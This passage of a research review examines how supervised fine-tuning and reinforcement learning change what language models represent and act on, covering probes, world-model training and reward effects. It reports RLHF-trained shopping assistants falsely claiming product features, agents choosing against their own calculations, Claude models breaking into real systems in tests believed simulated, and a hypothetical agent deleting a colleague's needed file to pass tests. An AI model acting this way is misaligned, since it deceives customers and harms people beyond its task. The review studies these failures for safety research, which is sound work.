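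Laubrock measures both answers and probes by $d'$, the separation between two classes in standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and negative values mean the ranking is backwards. The authorship column below is for summaries of textbook chapters.

| OLMo 2 7B | Word pairs: errors in 400 | Authorship: $d'$ of answers | Negated statements: $d'$ of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
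| Pretrained | 194 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| After SFT | 58 | −0.50 | 3.36 |
| After preference training | 49 | −0.46 | – |
| After RL | 48 | −0.44 | 3.10 |

The largest change came at SFT in every column, whether the answers improved or got worse. The probe for word pairs also changed most at SFT, rising from 0.787 to 0.953 and then levelling off. RL came last and started from a model that SFT had already changed, so these figures do not show what RL would do if applied directly to a pretrained model. Other abilities can still change during RL, as abstention did in Tülu 3.

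Laubrock compared the pretrained and final versions of six models. One test comes closer to measuring world knowledge than word pairs do, because it involves judging whether statements about diverse facts are true, and the model must supply those facts itself. The table shows $d'$ for probes refitted on each version and for the models' answers.

| Model | Probe: pretrained / final | Answers: pretrained / final |
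|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 / 2.05 | 1.79 / 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 / 2.09 | 1.41 / 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.89 / 1.64 | 1.61 / 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.82 / 1.93 | 0.81 / 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.24 / 2.26 | 1.64 / 1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.28 / 2.15 | 1.94 / 1.77 |

The probes changed little in five of the six models. OLMo 3 Think is the exception. Its probe and its answers declined together, as they would if some of the knowledge had become less accessible. Its answers had already dropped to 1.35 after SFT, so RL probably did not cause their decline. For the other models, the results suggest that full post-training left the truth of ordinary factual statements about as readable as before. (The pretrained Gemma models rarely used the requested answer words, so their answer scores are less reliable.)

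### Where supervised fine-tuning changed the answers

The models' answers about authorship were far less accurate than the probes. Across models, the probes' median $d'$ was 1.35 on short chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries, while the answers' $d'$ was often near or below zero. Post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the useful cues were ordinary features of vocabulary and style.

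Negated statements showed the opposite change. Refitted probes separated true from false perfectly in all six pretrained models, but several models answered poorly, and Apertus ranked the statements backwards ($d'$ = −0.88). Laubrock then trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones. In the pretrained Apertus, this probe also ranked them backwards ($d'$ = −1.43), as if it detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the probe scored +3.05 and the model's answers were perfect.

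To see where SFT had changed the authorship answers, Laubrock first tested probes from one version of each model on the other version. At the tokens of the text, the average loss from this transfer was at most 0.15. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss in the upper layers averaged 0.7 to 1.9. This difference may help explain why Duan found more damage than Tsatsos, since Duan's probes used only the last token of each prompt and Tsatsos's averaged the last eight. But refitted probes at the last token also got worse in four of the six models on at least one set of texts, so the information there had not merely moved.

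Laubrock then used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal states with those another version of it computed for the same prompt. The table shows $d'$ for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with states exchanged halfway through the network.

| States exchanged | Pretrained model receives SFT states | SFT model receives pretrained states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
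| Tokens of the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Tokens after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Swapping the states at the question and answer cue reversed the result, while swapping those at the text made almost no difference. By this depth, the change was in how the model used the text to answer the question.

The change began before the final layers, however. Laubrock also built hybrids by stitching one version's lower layers to the other's upper layers. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, combining the pretrained model's first 8 layers with the SFT model's upper layers was enough to restore performance. Some hybrids performed better or worse than both originals, so stitching locates the change only roughly. SFT sometimes changed the representation of the statement itself as well as the readout. For negated statements in OLMo 2, exchanging only the statement's states at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement.

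A small amount of targeted training could change the readout. Laubrock fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. Adding the judgments raised $d'$ for the answers from −0.06 to 2.18 on separate newspaper texts and from −0.12 to 1.39 on textbook summaries. It lowered $d'$ from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages, because the features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. Refitted probes could still identify the authorship of the chats about as well as before. The model had learned to use information it already represented, but it wrongly applied the rule it learned from news to chats.

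### Decodable information and the model's answers

When a probe is right and the model is wrong, the information may still have reached the output but been too weak to change the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example of this, which can be illustrated with a file that belongs to Ana or Ben equally often. Suppose the model's last internal state records the owner. The model always gives "Ana" a score of 0, and it gives "Ben" a score of −1 if Ben owns the file and −2 if Ana does, so it always answers "Ana". When Ben owns the file, the model is wrong and a probe of the internal state gives the right owner, but a probe of the two scores would too, because the score for "Ben" depends on who owns the file.

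They then compared the two kinds of probe on the errors of Pythia 1.4B, a small pretrained model. One probe used the last internal state and the other used the scores for the 25 possible answers. At the final checkpoint, neither was detectably better. In a separate test on Python programs, probes recovered the values of variables that six models had predicted wrongly, but never did better than the models' own scores. The correct value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of those cases. So when a probe recovers an answer that the model got wrong, the knowledge need not be hidden deep inside the model.

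Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations of Pythia 1.4B towards the answer a probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of 271 errors at the final checkpoint, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size. So the output can respond to that direction, but the unmodified model may compute its answers another way. A similar push hardly affected the choice of action in *Says Block, Still Acts*. Probe accuracy can still be informative without such a test. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), for example, probes of Rubik's Cube states helped predict the gains from GRPO.

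Most of the probes used during RL also looked for information that the prompt contained. Finding that a model retains "ledger: Ana" from earlier in a prompt does not show that it represents what deleting Ana's ledger would do to her. In a task where the text describes what several boxes contain and then how the contents are moved, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes identified the original contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the contents after the moves with an accuracy of at most 0.29. Knowledge of consequences is more like knowledge of the contents after the moves, because the text never states the outcome.

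## Representing a consequence and acting on it

To avoid deleting a shared file when that would harm a colleague, an agent has to predict the harm and take it into account when choosing a command. Predicting the harm requires a world model, an internal representation of the environment's state and how actions change it. Most of the evidence on how RL affects world models comes from puzzles and simulated households, where researchers can check an agent's predictions against what happens.

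### Task reward and the state of a Rubik's Cube

Every move on a Rubik's Cube has an exact outcome that a list of moves doesn't state. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks from scratch on 2×2 and 3×3 cubes. Each network read the colours of a scrambled cube and learned to write the shortest series of moves that solves it. It wasn't shown the colours after any move, so it had to track them internally. Some networks had first learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence. The last training stage was GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise.

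Linear probes then tested whether the networks' activations encoded the colour of each square. After brief training on moves alone, the probes' average accuracy was 0.39 on the small cube and 0.56 on the large one, compared with about 0.17 for guessing among six colours. The networks had therefore learned to represent the cube only partially. Prediction training on an eighth of the available data raised accuracy on the small cube to 0.75. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the probe's directions for the current cube with those for a different cube, and checked whether the network's next move suited the different cube. It did so more often in networks with prediction training, so their moves depended more on the represented state.

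To see whether a better world model helps RL, Gupta and colleagues compared 41 networks per cube size that differed only in their amount of prediction training. The correlation between probe accuracy before GRPO and the improvement from GRPO was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. The table divides the networks into six groups and gives each group's average improvement in percentage points.

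| Probe accuracy before GRPO | Gain on 2×2 cubes | Gain on 3×3 cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Second | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Third | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| Fourth | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Highest group | 23.9 | 6.0 |

The relationship is strong for the small cube. For the large one, the correlation of 0.84 reflects a difference of little more than one point, and the excluded group gained almost as much as the fifth. Gupta and colleagues explain the exclusion differently for each cube. The weakest networks on the small cube solved almost nothing, so GRPO had few successes to reinforce, while the weakest on the large cube had the most room to improve. Networks with more prediction training had also had more training overall, so the better world model may not account for the whole difference.

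These results suggest that a world model helps RL, but they don't show whether RL maintains one. Gupta and colleagues don't report probing the networks after GRPO. The reward also depends on the colour of every square, so the state of the cube is rewarded knowledge. A mark on one square that doesn't affect whether the cube counts as solved would be a closer parallel to the shared file. Probing for the mark's position before and after GRPO would show whether the network keeps track of information that doesn't affect the reward.

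### Training agents to predict their environment

Some researchers reward or train agents directly for predicting what their actions will do. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this before training on task reward (the reward for completing a task). The agent reads what has happened so far and a proposed action, then writes what it expects to observe next. It earns a reward of 1 if a separate text-comparison model scores the prediction as close enough in meaning to the real observation. The paper tests this method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding a knife and putting it on a side table, and on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

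| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Before prediction training, the models were poor at predicting these environments. Human judges, who didn't know which model had produced each prediction, accepted 11% of the predictions for ALFWorld and 13% of those for τ²-Bench. After the training, they accepted 67% and 61%. On τ²-Bench, the reward for predicting a tool's output measured overlapping wording, because the text-comparison model could miss an incorrect field. In a second test on τ²-Bench, with a different model playing the customer, adding task reward after prediction training raised the score only from 45.3% to 46.0%.

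Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, trained prediction and task performance together. They added two terms to the GRPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_t\,(L_{\text{SP}} + L_{\text{ID}})$$

$L_{\text{SP}}$ trains the agent to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. $L_{\text{ID}}$ trains it to infer the action from the observations before and after. The weight $\lambda_t$ shrinks towards zero during training, so task reward dominates by the end.

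A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 77.4% of ALFWorld tasks with the added terms and 72.8% without them. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it completed 67.0% with them and 56.8% without. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were under three points on both benchmarks. Success rates varied by about two to five points between repeated runs, and only the smaller model's WebShop gain is clearly larger than this variation. Doubling the weight $\lambda_t$ in the smaller model removed nearly all the benefit, which suggests that learning to predict can compete with learning the task.

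The gains from adding prediction training suggest that task reward alone does not teach agents everything useful about their environment. They are not evidence that task reward erodes knowledge the model already had, because the comparisons between task reward alone and the combined methods use success rates rather than prediction accuracy.

Learning to predict observations may also teach an agent little about side effects. On many systems, the command that deletes a file prints nothing when it succeeds. An agent trained to predict the next observation would learn to expect no output, but it wouldn't learn how the deletion affects a colleague who needed the file.

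### Wrong predictions and random rewards

An agent could also improve for reasons unrelated to what it learned about the environment. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained one copy to predict the true next observation, much as Yu and colleagues had done. For another copy, they replaced each true observation with a real one from a different situation, so the reward favoured wrong predictions. A third copy was rewarded by coin flip. They then judged each copy's predictions on 1,200 new actions and had it attempt ALFWorld tasks by choosing from a list of permitted actions.

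| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on mismatched observations predicted far worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks on a single attempt. In one episode, it reasoned that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work and considered using the stove. It tried the microwave anyway, which worked, and finished the task.

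Much of the improvement came from more basic changes. Before training, 63% of the model's steps failed to produce an action the environment could carry out, compared with 14% to 20% after training. The share of steps that repeated earlier ones fell from about 25% to 2–3%. Correct observations still helped somewhat on single attempts, but their advantage disappeared when the agent had to write its actions without a list. In that setting, the copy trained on correct observations solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 70.8% for the copy trained on mismatched observations and 74.1% for the one trained on coin flips.

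Che and colleagues also compared the copies at 710 fixed points in the tasks. The odds of preferring the true next observation to a false one were about 10,000 times as high for the copy trained on true observations as for the copy trained on mismatched ones. Yet after reasoning, the two copies chose similar actions. A large difference in a model's predictions can therefore have little effect on its actions.

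A control by Yu and colleagues appears to conflict with this. When they rewarded a model only for using the right format, its success on ALFWorld rose by just two points. The results may differ because a format reward gives GRPO no signal once every answer has the right format, whereas coin flips keep producing unequal rewards. However, coin flips favor no answer on average, so it is unclear why they helped. The training also included clipping and a small bonus for varied outputs, either of which could have contributed.

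The coin-flip copy also provides evidence on whether RL damages knowledge that doesn't affect the reward. Its predictions improved on ALFWorld, from 45.8% to 52.8% correct. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, they fell from 36.7% to 33.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the reward favoured mismatched observations, accuracy fell to 27.3% on ALFWorld and 10.1% on ScienceWorld. The knowledge was therefore suppressed when the reward worked against it but largely preserved when the reward was unrelated to it, as one would expect from the two-weight network.

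The coin-flip result is only indirect evidence about ordinary RL. The training prompts asked for predictions, so training kept exercising the skill the test measured. Training lasted about 620 steps at a low learning rate, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The test covered the immediate results of household actions, not whether those actions would harm anyone.

### The missing before-and-after test

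No published study appears to have tested a model's predictions of side effects, or probed its activations for them, both before and after RL on task reward alone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) helps explain the gap. Reinforcement-learning research has long included methods for training agents to avoid side effects, such as penalising an agent for making some states impossible to reach again. Research on language-model agents, by contrast, has mostly tested finished models. For example, ToolEmu simulates an agent's tools so that risky actions can do no damage, and R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise a risky series of actions when it reads one.

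*Software World Models* (2026) comes closest to the shared-file example. It trains a language model to predict which other parts of a software system a change will break, using the results of running such changes. Some changes pass their own tests but break another program that depends on the code. GRPO then rewards correct predictions. Because the reward covers side effects, the paper offers a way to teach this kind of foresight, but it does not test what happens to foresight when the reward does not cover it.

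### Calculating the best action and choosing another

An agent can also work out the right action and then choose a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a game in which the agent has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each with its own unknown average payout. The agent must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

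A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by scoring each button as its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent presses that button more often. In one version, the bonus after $n$ presses is $\sqrt{1/n}$. A button with an average payout of 0.54 after four presses scores 0.54 + 0.50, or 1.04, and one with an average of 1.13 after three presses scores about 1.71. A button the agent has never pressed has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before repeating any.

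Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). Those two choices differ only when some button is still untried, so the model was mostly avoiding untried buttons that its own calculation had ranked first.

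They then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions with RL, using the payouts as the reward and penalizing answers that contained no valid action. Both earned more. The smaller one at first tried fewer different buttons, but after 30,000 updates it tried about 12% more than before training. A bonus of 1 for pressing an untried button had a larger effect, raising the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

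Schmied and colleagues conclude that RL narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their main experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but reported the effects of RL for the smaller ones. Higher earnings after RL could come from better calculations, from acting on them more often, or both.

Acting on the calculation also increased reward in this game, so RL could strengthen the link between knowledge and action. The agents still explored less than they should have until the reward specifically encouraged exploration. An agent whose reward ignores harm to colleagues has no comparable incentive to act on what it knows about shared files.

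### Claims that depart from beliefs

In some settings, acting on knowledge lowers the reward. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants rewarded in training for satisfying the customer. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant could read about the cheapest product and recorded whether it claimed the product had the feature. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF (RL from human feedback).

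| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim that the product had the feature when it did than when it didn't. After RLHF, the difference was 30 points. The assistant still made fewer false claims when it had read that the feature was missing than when it had read nothing about it, so the information still affected its answers, though much less than before.

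Liang and colleagues also compared the assistant's claims with its "internal belief". To measure the belief, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to the answer. They summarise the relation between belief and claim in a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the belief, a number from 0 to 1, and the claim, which counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. Consistent lying also gives a low index, because a liar's claims follow beliefs in reverse.

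Suppose half the products have a feature, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the feature for products that have it and 0.1 for those that don't. If the model claims the feature only for the products that have it, the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for 70% of the others, the correlation falls to 0.42 and the index rises to 0.58, although the model's beliefs have not changed.

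In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The rise alone does not establish this, because the index would also rise if the beliefs became unreliable while the claims stayed accurate. Their stronger evidence is that RLHF increased positive claims most where the model's own stated probability was low. The multiple-choice question measures an answer rather than an internal representation, so the experiment compares two readouts of the same information. One readout changed much more than the other, much as the two-weight network kept its answer to a direct question after the information stopped affecting its action.

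Customers prefer to hear that the cheapest product has what they want, so an honest "no" tends to earn less reward than a false "yes". After RLHF, more than 80% of the responses received the highest rating. Statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, also became more common, and their estimated harm to customers nearly doubled.

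Of the experiments discussed here, this one shows most clearly that reward training can weaken the influence of available knowledge. Its reward was based on satisfaction, and such a reward can favour false statements. A reward for passing software tests would have the same effect only if considering colleagues made the tests harder to pass.

### Evidence that an agent discounts

An agent can also fail to act on what it knows because it gives too much weight to an earlier assumption. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measures this in small language models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. The training games came from an ideal player that weighed prior expectations against new evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. Before RL, the models copied that player's hedging and switched to another option after each failure about as often as the player would. RL replaced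 the hedging with firm decisions, but it did not make the models stubborn in general. Whether RL makes an agent stick with a wrong assumption depends on how often the right action succeeds when the original model tries it, and on how much experience of that success the agent gets during RL.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted signs that the systems were real, so the models had the relevant evidence.

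The incidents do not show whether or how much RL affected the models' behavior, because there is no comparison with the same models before RL, and the instructions also gave the models a reason to assume a simulation. RL could plausibly have contributed. If nearly all of an agent's training environments are simulated, stopping because a system might be real will almost never earn a reward, so RL will rarely reinforce it.

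### Foresight and its weight in the shared folder

A simple calculation separates failures of foresight from failures to act on it. Suppose that deleting the shared file raises the agent's chance of passing the tests by 0.3. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to harming a colleague, and let $w$ be how much that harm counts in its choice, on a scale where passing the tests counts as 1. The agent deletes the file if

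$$0.3 > w\,p$$

The table compares an agent before training with two versions that training could produce. The last column shows what each would choose if it learned for certain that a colleague needs the file ($p = 1$).

| Agent | $p$ | $w$ | $w\,p$ | Choice | Choice if certain of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Keeps the file | Keeps the file |
| Foresight weakened | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Deletes it | Keeps the file |
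| Weight reduced | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Deletes it | Deletes it |

The experiments on prediction concern $p$. Che and colleagues' coin-flip result suggests that foresight can survive a moderate amount of RL that doesn't reward it, while the mismatched observations show that rewarding wrong predictions can damage it quickly. The work on buttons and shopping mostly concerns $w$, because the agents had already calculated the best action or read the relevant fact. RL probably increased the weight of that knowledge in the button game, where acting on it earned reward, and the weight fell in the shop, where honesty reduced reward. A coding reward could increase the weight if checking who uses a file helps the agent pass its tests, decrease it if checking uses up steps the agent needs, or leave it unchanged if checking makes no difference.

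The computer-use agents in *SEAM* completed far fewer harmful tasks when the user stated the hazard in one sentence. By the calculation above, this suggests that many of them had failed to foresee the harm while acting, even though they could identify it when asked. But a warning also signals that the user cares about the harm, which could raise $w$ as well as $p$. A cleaner test would put the fact in a neutral source, such as a log showing that a colleague opens the file every morning, after confirming that the agent understands what the log implies. Running this test on the same model before and after RL on coding tasks would help show whether training had changed the agent's foresight or the weight it gives to harm.
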